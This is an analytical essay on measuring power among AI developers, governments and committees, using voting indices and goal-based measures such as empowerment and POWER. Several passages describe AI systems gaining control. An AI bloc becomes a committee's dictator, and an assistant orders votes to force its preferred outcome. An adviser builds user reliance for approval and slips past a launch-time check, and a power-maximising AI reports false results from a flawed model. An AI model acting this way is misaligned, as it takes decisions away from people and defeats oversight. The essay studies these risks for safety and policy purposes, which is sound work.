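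This happens because the indices correspond to different assumptions about how the other members vote. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2026) sets out a result by the mathematician Philip Straffin. A member's absolute Banzhaf index is its chance of being critical if every other member independently votes yes with probability 1/2. The Shapley–Shubik index is that chance if every other member independently votes yes with the same probability *p*, where *p* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

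The figure of 25% follows from the second assumption. The large member's 20% is critical if the small members' yes votes come to between 30% and 50% of the total. When there are very many small members, a fraction *p* of them vote yes, which supplies 80% × *p* of all votes. This is between 30% and 50% if *p* is between 0.375 and 0.625, which has a probability of 1/4. If the small members toss coins instead, about half of them vote yes every time, supplying about 40% of all votes, so the large member almost always decides.

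A modeller therefore has to judge whether the small members' votes would cancel out or move together. The votes of 300 small AI firms may mostly cancel out if the firms have unrelated interests, but may move together if the firms all respond to the same news or take advice from the same AI system. In a study of shareholder meetings, the economist Dennis Leech found that the Shapley–Shubik index underestimates the largest shareholder's influence when there are a few large shareholders and many small ones (cited in Petróczy; Felsenthal and Machover). But those shareholders did not share an AI adviser, so the finding may not apply to firms that do.

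Felsenthal and Machover think the two indices measure different things. The Banzhaf index measures a member's influence, or I-power, which is the chance that their vote changes the decision. Shapley and Shubik derived theirs from a theory of bargaining in which the winning coalition divides a fixed prize, so it measures a member's expected share of the prize, or P-power. The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that a committee usually decides whether to take some action, and the winners can't divide up the consequences. He allowed for exceptions, such as a party convention that chooses a candidate who will have favours to hand out.

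Both cases could arise among the three developers. If they vote on whether to allow a risky training run, everyone lives with the result, and the Banzhaf index is more suitable. If they vote on how to divide a fixed stock of chips, and the winners keep all of it, the Shapley–Shubik index is more suitable. The Shapley–Shubik index also assumes that the winners make a deal in advance and check that everybody kept to it, so Felsenthal and Machover say it can't apply to a secret ballot. They suspect no consistent mathematical account of P-power exists.

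Felsenthal nevertheless proposed his own index of P-power in 2016. He assumed that only the smallest decisive coalitions form, because each member's share is larger when fewer members divide the prize. In the three-developer example, the smallest coalitions are A with B and A with C, which gives A, B and C shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues conclude that no single index suits every context. A modeller who reports A's share of power as 60%, 67% or 50% ought to say what the figure measures.

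A common error in using these indices is to compare shares under different rules. In a group of three equal members, each has a Banzhaf share of 1/3 under both majority rule and unanimity. But each member's absolute index is 1/2 under majority rule and only 1/4 under unanimity, so unanimity halves everyone's influence. Unlike shares, which always add up to 1, the absolute index can fall for every member at once.

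The other error is to add up the members' indices to find a group's power. In *Voting power measurement* (2005), Felsenthal and Machover trace this mistake to the habit of treating influence like money. Under the Council's 1958 rule, the absolute indices of France, Germany and Belgium add up to 0.8125. If the three had agreed always to vote together, their bloc's index would have been 0.75.

### AI systems in the decisive coalitions

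*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses decisive coalitions to track how much say people keep in collective decisions. The concept comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a joint decision. A coalition is decisive for one option over another if the group chooses the first whenever everyone in the coalition prefers it. A coalition may be decisive for some choices but not others, as when a finance committee controls the budget but not appointments.

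Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which AI could reduce human agency:

- In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions.
- In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own, which changes who belongs to the decisive coalitions.
- In AI agenda control, AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide.

To follow these changes, they propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and their composition.

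For example, in a five-seat committee with majority rule, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. Suppose first that two people leave and are not replaced. Two votes are now enough, and there are only three minimal coalitions, each with two members. All three coalitions are still entirely human, and each remaining person's absolute Banzhaf index has risen from 3/8 to 1/2. The two who left have lost their voting power, but an analyst who looked only at the remaining members would miss this.

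If AI systems take over seats instead, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three members each, and only their composition changes.

| Seats held by AI systems | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The number of all-human coalitions falls most with the first AI seat, from ten to four, but the four remaining people can still pass whatever they agree on. With two AI seats, the three remaining people can pass a measure without an AI vote only if they are unanimous. With three AI seats, the two remaining people can pass nothing without an AI system's vote, and the AI systems can pass anything without a human vote. Losing the last all-human coalition probably matters more than losing the first six, so a simple count could cause too much alarm early on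 and too little later.

So far the AI systems have voted independently, but copies of one model with the same instructions may always vote alike. Felsenthal and Machover's definition of a voter includes a bloc whose members always act as one, so the two AI seats become a single voter with two votes, alongside three people with one vote each. The bloc can win with any one person, while the three people can win without it only if they all vote together. Both indices give the bloc 1/2 of the power and each person 1/6, although the bloc has only two fifths of the seats. Each person's absolute index falls from 3/8 to 1/4.

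If three AI seats on a five-seat committee always vote alike, and the committee decides by simple majority, the three together are a dictator. The ten minimal winning coalitions become one, and the two people become null players, whose votes never change the outcome. Installing the same model in three seats that had previously run different ones would be enough to cause this, without any change to the rules or the seats.

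The AI systems might also vote together without being identical. The game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced "a priori unions" to model groups whose members tend to cooperate. The unions first bargain with one another as single players, and the members of each union then bargain over what it has won. A modeller could use this if the AI systems came from competing developers but usually voted the same way. It would make little sense for exact copies, which would have nothing to bargain about.

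The committee with a three-seat AI bloc has reached what Moon and Boudreaux call the terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They suggest measuring how far a real institution is from this state, which they treat as the point of irreversibility. But having only one minimal coalition does not by itself show that humans have lost agency. A five-person committee that requires unanimity also has just one minimal coalition, made up of all five members. The other two metrics are needed to distinguish that committee from one where an AI system decides alone.

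In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux gives three reasons to think the end state would be irreversible. The AI systems would have to choose to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to take it back, and removing AI systems from every institution that relied on them would be very costly. The first reason follows from the model if "all choices" includes the choice of rules, because people would then have no vote on changing them. The other two are predictions about skills and costs, which listing coalitions could not establish.

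Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as military decisions and critical infrastructure. In the five-seat committee with three AI systems, requiring at least one human vote for every decision would prevent the AI systems from deciding alone, but they would need to persuade only one of the two people. If decisions instead required four of the five votes and AI systems held two seats, the AI systems could not pass anything alone, but neither could the three people.

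### Agenda control and choices with several options

Agenda control is harder to detect with these tools, because the AI system may have no vote. Suppose five people hold all the seats, but an AI assistant screens proposals before they reach the committee. All ten minimal coalitions still consist only of people. To represent the screening, a modeller has to add the assistant as a player who must approve every proposal. Each minimal coalition then has four members, three people and the assistant, and each person's absolute Banzhaf index is 3/16, half of what it was. This calculation is simple, but the modeller has to know about the screening, which the minutes of the meetings may not reveal. Boudreaux calls this route the most subtle, since people would not know which options the AI system had left out.

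Even an assistant that hides nothing could control the result if it chooses the order of votes. Suppose a committee of three has to devote a shared data centre to medicine, defence or climate research. The members rank the options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Medicine | Defence | Climate |
| Member 2 | Defence | Climate | Medicine |
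| Member 3 | Climate | Medicine | Defence |

A majority prefers medicine to defence, another prefers defence to climate, and a third prefers climate to medicine. If the members vote honestly, the assistant can get whichever option it likes by holding a vote between the other two first and then putting its favourite against the winner. To get medicine, for example, it starts with defence against climate. Defence wins, and medicine then beats defence. Both indices would give each member a third of the power and the assistant none.

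Simple games allow only yes-or-no decisions, so they can't represent a choice among more than two options. Petróczy describes an extension by Kurz and colleagues (2021), which measures a member's influence as the probability that a random change in its preferences alters the outcome. Kurz and colleagues applied it to the choice of the IMF's managing director and found that the voting method often affected the distribution of influence more than changes in voting weights did.

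Basteck and Lojkine go further by using menus to measure power in any mechanism, meaning any procedure that turns participants' stated preferences into an outcome. A participant's menu is the set of outcomes it could bring about by changing what it states while everyone else's statements stay the same. In a yes-or-no vote, a member's menu contains two outcomes if its vote decides the result and one otherwise, so the menu's expected size is 1 plus the member's chance of being critical. If the other members vote by coin toss, the expected size is 1.75 for developer A and 1.25 for B.

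The method also covers procedures with no voting, such as the allocation of scarce resources. In an example adapted from Basteck and Lojkine, three developers choose among three data centres. A picks first, B picks from the remaining two, and C takes the last. B and C both prefer centre 1 to centre 2 and centre 2 to centre 3. A's menu for itself contains all three centres, which Basteck and Lojkine call A's freedom. If A takes centre 1, B gets centre 2, and if A takes either of the others, B gets centre 1. A's menu for B therefore contains two centres, and this is A's power over B. B has no power over A. A similar comparison could show whether a system for allocating computing capacity gives one developer control over what its rivals receive.

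Basteck and Lojkine study procedures that always produce an efficient allocation and that no group can manipulate by misstating its preferences. They prove that with at least four participants, no such procedure can both guarantee everyone the chance of a free choice and keep each participant's power over every other to a minimum. Under turn-taking, nobody can ever move another participant between more than two outcomes, but the order determines in advance who has more freedom. Under top trading cycles, where participants each start with one object and trade, everyone has a completely free choice for at least some preferences of the others, but for some preferences one participant can determine exactly what another gets.

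They also show that in the trading procedure, the participants whose initial objects have the highest market value have the most freedom. They take this to suggest that property can confer a kind of power even in competitive markets, without any monopoly. If so, after a regulator broke up a dominant developer, whoever owned the most valuable chips might still have power over everyone else.

The method's main restriction is that it covers only mechanisms in which nobody gains by misstating their preferences. The vote on the data centre fails this condition. If the assistant is trying to get medicine, member 2 does better by voting for climate instead of defence in the first round, because climate then wins both rounds and member 2 gets its second choice instead of its last. The method also does not currently cover threats and bargains, which make up much of the power that developers and states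 have over one another.

### What the rule does not determine

The Banzhaf figures above treat every combination of votes as equally likely, and the Shapley–Shubik figures treat every order as equally likely, but real members have allies and enemies. Suppose B is A's rival and always votes the opposite way. Whenever A wants to pass something, C now has the deciding vote, despite holding only one vote in a hundred, and its chance of being critical rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Neither standard index can show this, because both give B and C equal scores whatever their relations with A.

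Felsenthal and Machover reply that such criticism mistakes the purpose of the indices. They distinguish a priori voting power, which comes only from the voting rule, from actual voting power, which also depends on diplomacy, political pressure and what the members want. To measure a priori power, an analyst has to leave out these other factors deliberately. In 1995 the EU gave its four largest countries ten votes each. The designers were trying to equalise only the countries' a priori power, and nobody expected the four to be equally influential. Felsenthal and Machover compare this to equality before the law, which does not promise that everyone will do equally well.

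This reply seems right for anyone designing an institution. The founders of a joint body of AI developers can't know who will be allied with whom in ten years, and they should want to know that 49 votes may give no more power than one. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know how concentrated power is today. In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (2000), Felsenthal and Machover themselves stressed the need for a unified approach to a priori and actual voting power.

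Menus may be part of such an approach. Felsenthal and Machover worried that once analysts include everyone's real preferences, they merely record who gets what instead of studying who can get it. Basteck and Lojkine avoid this by holding the others' actual preferences fixed and varying only those of the member whose power they are measuring. Suppose A and B are known to favour a training run and C opposes it. Either A or B could stop the run by changing its mind, but C could not affect the decision. B and C have the same a priori power, but of the two, only B has actual power over this decision. The analyst still has to find out what the others really want, which is easier for a recorded vote than for a private negotiation.

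These methods don't help where there is no voting rule. When a developer threatens to withdraw its software from a state, for example, no quota determines who wins. A modeller could write down a simple game in which the state is decisive if it has a substitute supplier and the developer is decisive otherwise. But a power index calculated from that game would only restate the modeller's own judgement about who would prevail.

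Rules can also exist without binding anyone. If A loses the vote on its training run, it might leave the joint body and start the run anyway. The vote matters only if somebody can make A comply, such as a government that can cut off its chips. A's Banzhaf share of 3/5 is calculated from the voting rule, so it describes A's power over training runs only if the rule is followed. Before relying on an index, a modeller should therefore check whether powerful members have obeyed votes they lost.

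A committee may also follow its formal rules but leave the real decision to its AI system by approving whatever the system recommends. RAND's interview suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how broad the AI system's authority is. A low override rate is ambiguous, since members may simply agree with good advice. A better test would follow Dahl's approach and compare what the committee does after different recommendations. In a training exercise, for example, researchers could give similar committees the same case with opposite recommendations. If each committee does as its AI system advises, the system has a great deal of power over the decision, which counting seats would not reveal.

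## Measuring power as the range of goals an actor can attain

Developers and governments mostly deal with each other without voting, so there are no decisive coalitions to count. An analyst can instead estimate an actor's "power to", meaning what it could bring about if it tried. A goal-attainment measure takes a list of goals the actor might have and combines its chances of reaching each one. The list covers many possible goals and not just the actor's present ones, so happening to agree with its AI supplier adds little to a government's score.

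These measures come from research on artificial agents. Several researchers now use them to ask whether AI systems are gaining power or people are losing it.

### A ministry and its data centre

The measures start from the same kind of model, called a Markov decision process when there is only one actor. It contains a set of states, each a complete description of the world. For each state, it specifies the actions available to the actor and the probability that each action leads to each next state. Most of the measures add a set of possible goals.

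Suppose a ministry owns a data centre that an AI developer runs for it (the ministry and government examples here are invented). After the starting state there are four possible world states, in which the centre works on medicine, climate research, defence or policing. The ministry's possible goals are these four uses, and its actions are the orders it gives the developer. The contract determines what follows from each order:

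- With a full contract, the ministry can order any of the four uses and gets what it orders.
- With a narrow contract, it can order only medicine or defence, and gets what it orders.
- With a vague contract, it can order "research" or "security". The developer then tosses a coin between medicine and climate research, or between defence and policing.
- With a fixed contract, the centre works on medicine whatever the ministry says.
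- With a lottery contract, the developer picks one of the four uses at random whatever the ministry says.

A realistic model would have many steps, so that this year's order affects next year's options. The actor would then need a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation it might reach.

### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which they based on the theory of communication. They treated an actor's actions as a message sent into the world and the later state of the world as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, or the most information that could pass through it:

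empowerment = max [*H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*)]

*H* is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits, so four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the next world state *S*′ before the action *A* is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The maximum is over all the ways the actor could choose its actions, including at random. The introductory survey *Empowerment* (2013) explains that the actor need not choose its actions in the way that gives the maximum, because the measure concerns its potential influence.

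With the full contract, the ministry could make all four uses equally likely, and its order would determine which one happens, so its empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. With the vague contract, the order still leaves two equally likely uses, so empowerment is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. With the lottery contract, it is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. In general, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), an actor with no control has 0 bits of empowerment, and one that can bring about any of *N* states has log₂ *N* bits.

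The original definition of empowerment counts only changes that the actor's sensors can detect. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but cannot sense where the box is. Pushing the box adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. A government that could not observe the effects of its policies would score low for the same reason.

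Because empowerment leaves out goals, it can be high when an actor can achieve nothing it might want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One interface offers seven switches, none of which affects any goal. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories and empowerment is 9 bits. Another interface lets the person reach any of the four goals with certainty, but allows only 13 histories, so empowerment is about 3.7 bits. An AI assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would offer the switches. Similarly, a developer could give the ministry hundreds of settings for the data centre's control panel but no say in what the centre works on.

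Channel capacity is also "notoriously expensive to compute" (*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, 2021), so researchers usually approximate it. The formula is also difficult to use for studying power because it describes a single actor. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that it does not extend directly to several agents who affect one another.

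### POWER

Alex Turner and colleagues proposed a measure that does include goals. They write it in capitals, as POWER, to distinguish it from the everyday word. A reward function *R* gives each world state a number for how much an actor with a particular goal would like it. In a simple form,

POWER(*s*) = average over *R* of the best expected reward attainable from *s*

Suppose the ministry's reward for each use of the data centre could be any number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely and the four rewards independent. With the full contract, the ministry gets its favourite of the four uses, which is worth 0.8 on average. With the narrow contract, it can choose the better of two uses, which is worth about 0.67 on average. With the fixed contract, it has no choice but still receives the average reward for medicine, which is 0.5.

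So POWER includes some luck. If the modeller assumed that every use was worth at least 0.9, even the ministry with no choice would score at least that much. The modeller chooses the distribution of rewards, and this choice affects more than the scale of the scores. If nearly all the plausible reward functions favour medicine, a contract that guarantees medicine is almost as good as one that offers everything.

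Turner and colleagues used POWER to show that, under certain conditions, the best policy for most goals tends to be one that gains or keeps POWER. Philosophers including David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney have criticised this kind of theorem. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, the mathematician Oberman (2026) writes that they think the theorems' results come from the assumed distribution of rewards.

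### Heitzig and Potham's measure

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a measure of human power from axioms. They begin with a person's capability to attain a single goal *g*, where a goal is a set of world states in which the person would have what they want:

*C*(*s*, *g*) = 1 if state *s* already meets the goal

*C*(*s*, *g*) = *γ* × the expected value of *C* at the next state, otherwise

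*C* is 0 at a final state that doesn't meet the goal. Capability is therefore the probability that the person reaches the goal, reduced by the discount factor *γ* for each step it takes. The probability depends on how the person would act if they had that goal, and on how everyone else would act, including any AI system. Individual power then combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

*I*(*s*) = log₂ Σ *C*(*s*, *g*)^*ζ*

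Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from their axioms in stages. They assume that the names of the goals do not matter, that more capability always means more power, and that adding an unreachable goal does not change a person's power. They also assume that if a person is equally capable of reaching a goal in two states, that goal does not affect which state gives them more power. Together, these assumptions imply that power depends on a sum with one term for each goal.

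The next axiom favours reliability. It requires power to rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so chances of 0.9 and 0.1 count for more than two chances of 0.5. Another axiom requires that delaying every goal equally never reverses a comparison between two states. Only terms that are powers of *C*, with an exponent *ζ* greater than 1, satisfy both. Finally, power over unrelated matters must equal the sum of the power over each. Someone who can choose among four outcomes in one matter and four in another has 16 combinations available, and a base-2 logarithm turns 4 × 4 into 2 + 2.

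With *ζ* = 2 and no discounting, the full contract gives the ministry log₂(4 × 1²) = 2 bits of power. With the vague contract, the ministry has a 1/2 chance of getting whichever use it wants, so its power is log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

These figures simplify the theory in two ways, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also do. They leave out discounting, though the axioms require some, and they include no goal that the starting state meets, though the axioms require every world state to meet at least one. If leaving the data centre idle were a fifth goal, which the ministry has attained at the start, the two scores would be about 2.3 bits and 1 bit.

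| Contract | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | Heitzig and Potham's measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: any of four uses | 2 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Narrow: either of two uses | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Vague: either of two coin tosses | 1 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Fixed: medicine regardless | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Lottery: random regardless | 0 | 0.50 | −2 |

The vague contract is the most awkward case for Heitzig and Potham's measure. The ministry can keep the data centre out of police hands by ordering research, yet it scores no higher than a ministry that can change nothing. This is partly due to the exponent, since the score would be 1 bit with *ζ* = 1, and partly due to the list of goals. If the ministry cared only whether the centre did research or security work, it could attain either goal with certainty and would again score 1 bit.

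Heitzig and Potham choose *ζ* = 2 mainly for symmetry. Someone who fully controls which of four outcomes happens scores 2, and someone who faces pure chance scores −2, as if nature had all the power. Heitzig and Potham say little about whether people would trade choice against reliability at this rate. The measure also does not isolate influence. The ministry has no influence under either the fixed or the lottery contract, but it scores 2 bits less under the lottery.

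Their measure has the advantage that it can represent people who make mistakes. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives this person the most power, 2.4 bits, when the menu has about 19 options. With 100 options, the person's power falls to 1.5 bits because there are so many wrong choices. Empowerment would rise from 4.2 to 6.6 bits over the same range. POWER also assumes that the actor plays as well as possible, so neither of the older measures can show that a government has lost power because it no longer understands its options.

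Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if a person can reliably attain many separate goals, their empowerment cannot be small. The reverse doesn't hold, as the seven switches show. They also ranked states in 1,000 simulated environments by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with Heitzig and Potham's measure at *ζ* = 1. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Every outcome in these environments was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches, and the two rankings could disagree much more elsewhere.

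### From one person to many

Heitzig and Potham want an AI system to look after the power of a whole population, so they also combine individual scores:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξ* *I*)

The sum is over people, and *ξ* is a parameter for aversion to inequality. The form again follows from axioms. One axiom is that transferring power from a stronger person to a weaker one improves the total, provided the weaker one does not overtake the stronger.

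With *ξ* = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of −log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other 0, the combined score is −log₂(1/16 + 1) ≈ −0.09. Both pairs have 4 bits in total, but the unequal pair scores much lower. Giving the stronger person more bits would hardly raise the combined score, because their term in the sum is already close to zero.

Some losses of power cannot be offset by any gain to others. If *ξ* = 1 and two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one would compensate for the other losing their bit. At *ξ* = 3, a person's last bit outweighs any gain to seven others who started with 1 bit each. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may look extreme and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. An AI system that followed the rule would refuse to disempower one person even to give several others much more power.

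*P* responds to concentration, but it is not a concentration index. Two people with 0 bits each together score −1, which is lower than the unequal pair's −0.09. This is useful when everyone loses power to AI systems, because *P* falls even if people remain equal. However, an analyst who sees *P* fall can't tell from *P* alone whether power has become more concentrated or everyone has less of it. *P* also depends on population size. One person with 2 bits scores 2, and adding a second with 2 bits lowers the score to 1, so it would make little sense to compare countries by *P*.

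### POWER in games with several players

POWER has a version for several players. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a 2021 post he wrote with Turner as his mentor, defines a player's POWER as the best average reward the player could get if everyone else kept to their current strategies:

POWER of *i* = average over *i*'s possible goals of the best expected reward *i* could get, given the others' strategies

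The main result is that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, *c*, the players' POWER adds up to at least *c*. The sum is exactly *c* only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

Suppose two developers compete for a government contract worth 1. Each sends its team to either the capital or a second city. The first developer wins if both choose the same city, and the second wins if they choose different ones. If both always choose the capital, the first developer wins every time and has a POWER of 1. But the second also has a POWER of 1, because it could win every time by going to the other city. The total is 2, although there is only one contract. If both choose by coin toss, neither can do better than an even chance, so each has a POWER of 0.5 and the total falls to 1.

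Better play by one developer therefore lowers its rival's POWER, by removing mistakes the rival could exploit, but doesn't raise its own. Stavrianos takes this to suggest that power becomes scarcer as agents become more capable. One commenter thought it obvious that when one player gets better at a constant-sum game, the others have less room to get what they want. Turner replied that the result had surprised him, and that he had expected total POWER to be constant for every set of strategies.

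The result is less informative about most dealings between developers and governments, which are not constant-sum because both sides can gain from a contract or lose from a war. The definition also assumes that the other actors' strategies are known, which they rarely are. Turner pointed out that it also leaves out the power that comes from committing first, as when a driver in a game of chicken tears off the steering wheel so that the other has to swerve. A developer that credibly threatened to withdraw its software would have this kind of advantage.

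### Power lost through advice

Turner at first thought of power as the ability to enforce one's will against the best efforts of everyone else, but decided this "wasn't quite right". Oberman uses a similar idea to study an AI system that can only give advice. People may gradually stop checking what such a system tells them, even though it seems safe because they are free to ignore it.

In Oberman's model, *ε* is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes after each message:

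new *ε* = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

Here *η* is how strongly the message builds reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman wants a measure of power for this setting to meet four conditions:

- It does not depend on a probability distribution over goals.
- It measures the ability to change outcomes and not how good the available outcomes happen to be.
- The adviser's power is zero if its messages have no effect, and equals that of an agent acting directly if the person always complies.
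- It yields a single number for how much the person has lost.

In Oberman's view, POWER fails the first two conditions and empowerment fails the last.

He then measures the person's power and the adviser's power differently. The person's power is what they can guarantee for each possible goal, whatever the adviser says:

guaranteed value = max over the person's policies of [min over the adviser's messages of the person's expected value]

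The person's policy cannot depend on the messages, so it describes what they would do when not following the advice. The adviser's power is the furthest it could move events from the course they would have taken without it. Oberman treats the person's power and the adviser's power separately because a person needs to know what they can still secure, whereas an adviser may be dangerous because of what it can destroy. If an adviser could wreck the data centre but not operate it, a list of useful goals would leave out most of its power.

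A ministry that depends entirely on an AI system which does exactly what the ministry wants is very powerful by Heitzig and Potham's measure, which uses the system's expected behaviour, but has hardly any power by Oberman's, which uses the worst behaviour the system could choose. The two measures would differ in the same way about the subjects of the mild ruler who could strip everyone of a say but doesn't. Oberman's approach seems better suited to measuring concentration, since people cannot count on the ruler staying mild. It can be too strict, though. Few people could guarantee much if everyone they dealt with turned against them, so the modeller has to decide whose hostility to allow for.

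Oberman proves that, for any goal, relying more on the adviser never increases what the person can guarantee. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone, including carrying on as before.

Oberman's theorem about safeguards concerns a regulator who checks an adviser once, at launch. The regulator confirms that reliance is low and that no message can shift behaviour by more than the current level of reliance. Every message passes the second check, because a message affects only the share of behaviour that follows advice. But an adviser rewarded for approval may find it worthwhile to build reliance. Oberman shows that the regulator cannot use the level of reliance at launch to limit the eventual loss without also considering how much the adviser values future approval.

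In his example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Without advice, the person would always choose the hard one. The adviser can give a plain answer or a message that builds reliance, and both recommend the easy task. The message that builds reliance reduces the approval the adviser receives by 0.1 in that round. If reliance starts at zero, the message raises it by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. If the adviser values each round at 95% of the one before, it gains from sending the message only in sessions of at least 16 rounds. In sessions of 15 rounds that all start from zero reliance, the adviser's best policy is never to build reliance.

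If the relationship has no end and reliance doesn't fade, Oberman's formulas imply that the adviser should build reliance for 64 rounds, to about 47%. The person can then guarantee only about 0.53 a round. If the adviser values each round at 99% of the one before, it should stop building reliance at about 90%. The check at launch would have been the same in both cases.

Two other safeguards are more effective. Capping the person's reliance at a level the conversation cannot change limits how far their guarantee can fall. Regularly wiping the system's memory of the person can remove its incentive to build reliance, if sessions are short enough. Neither safeguard restores what the person has already lost by following bad advice.

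The model uses a deliberately oversimplified formula for reliance and assumes that the person's goals are fixed. It therefore does not cover an adviser that changes what people want, a kind of power Lukes described. It also leaves out the gradual loss of skill, which Oberman says neither safeguard would prevent. He also notes that the people who enforce a cap may themselves rely on AI advice.

### Helping one person at another's expense

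Heitzig and Potham's aggregate would penalise an AI system for weakening one person to help another, but most assistants serve a single user. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how helping one user affects other people nearby. For example, an assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager makes it harder for the manager's colleagues to organise their own work.

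They measured a bystander's loss by comparing two assistants in the same environment:

loss = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

This formula sums empowerment over a whole episode and measures the information that actually passes from actions to outcomes, not the maximum that could pass. The test worlds were five-by-five grids where a simulated user and a simulated bystander each tried to reach their own targets, and the assistant could move boxes that blocked their way. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and trained assistants with two objectives, maximising the user's empowerment and inferring the user's goal to help with it.

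The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. Both extremes came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. With these abilities, assistants that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, compared with 27% for those that maximised the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment-maximising assistants had less reason to freeze anyone, because their calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

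More capable assistants did not always do more harm, so the choice of objective may matter as much as a limit on abilities. But the percentages are relative to a reference assistant that acted at random. If that assistant also froze the bystander at random, the baseline was already low, and 27% may understate what the bystander lost compared with having no assistant.

When Yang and colleagues trained assistants to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52% of the layouts where an assistant that served only the user had done harm, and saw no significant change in the rest. This objective led the user to reach fewer targets, so a developer whose customers pay for results would have a reason not to adopt it. The simulated bystanders never adapted, whereas real colleagues might start booking rooms earlier or complain to the manager.

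### Which goals and which world states to count

Any measure that adds up goals depends on how finely the modeller divides them. With the full contract, the ministry had four goals and 2 bits of power. If the modeller splits medicine into eight goals, one for each disease the centre might study, and the ministry can attain any of them, it has 11 goals and log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits under the same contract. By the same arithmetic, an actor that can choose among eight logo designs has more power than one that can choose between war and peace.

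Overlapping goals cause a different problem, because they can lead the measure to count what Barry calls luck as power. Suppose the modeller lists "the centre does medicine", "the centre does research", "the centre does civilian work" and "the centre is in use". With the fixed contract, all four goals are met without the ministry doing anything, yet the ministry scores 2 bits.

Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals come in more variations than others, or are much broader, and that someone could manipulate the list of goals. They suggest deriving the goals from the model itself by making every world state a goal. This removes one arbitrary choice but makes the result depend on how finely the model divides the world, which is just as arbitrary. Empowerment has the same weakness, because it counts distinguishable states. Weighting goals by importance would keep goals about logo designs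 from outweighing goals about war and peace, but somebody would have to set the weights. Lukes and Haglund thought nobody could compare actors' overall power without making this kind of value judgement.

Oberman shows how to compare some positions without a list of goals or weights. One position gives at least as much power as another if every future available from the second is also available from the first. Every sensible measure must be consistent with this ranking. The full contract gives at least as much power as any of the other four, because the ministry could reproduce the narrow, vague, fixed or lottery contract by giving suitable orders. But many pairs have no ranking, such as Oberman's example of a rich person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere.

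All of these measures need a model of what would happen after each action, and Heitzig and Potham's also needs a model of how people behave. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of their work, gives methods for calculating power once someone supplies such a model. Building one for a society would be far harder than the calculation. In the later version, they warn that an AI system that maximises measured power could benefit from an inaccurate model or list of goals. It would then report that people were powerful when they weren't. An independent body should therefore choose the goals and check the model if a developer wants to use such a measure as evidence that its system is safe.

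### What could carry over to firms and governments

The test worlds so far have had only a few actions or 25 squares, so we can learn little about real institutions from their numerical results. Asking which of many possible goals an actor could attain may still be useful, with estimates from experts or exercises in place of a full model.

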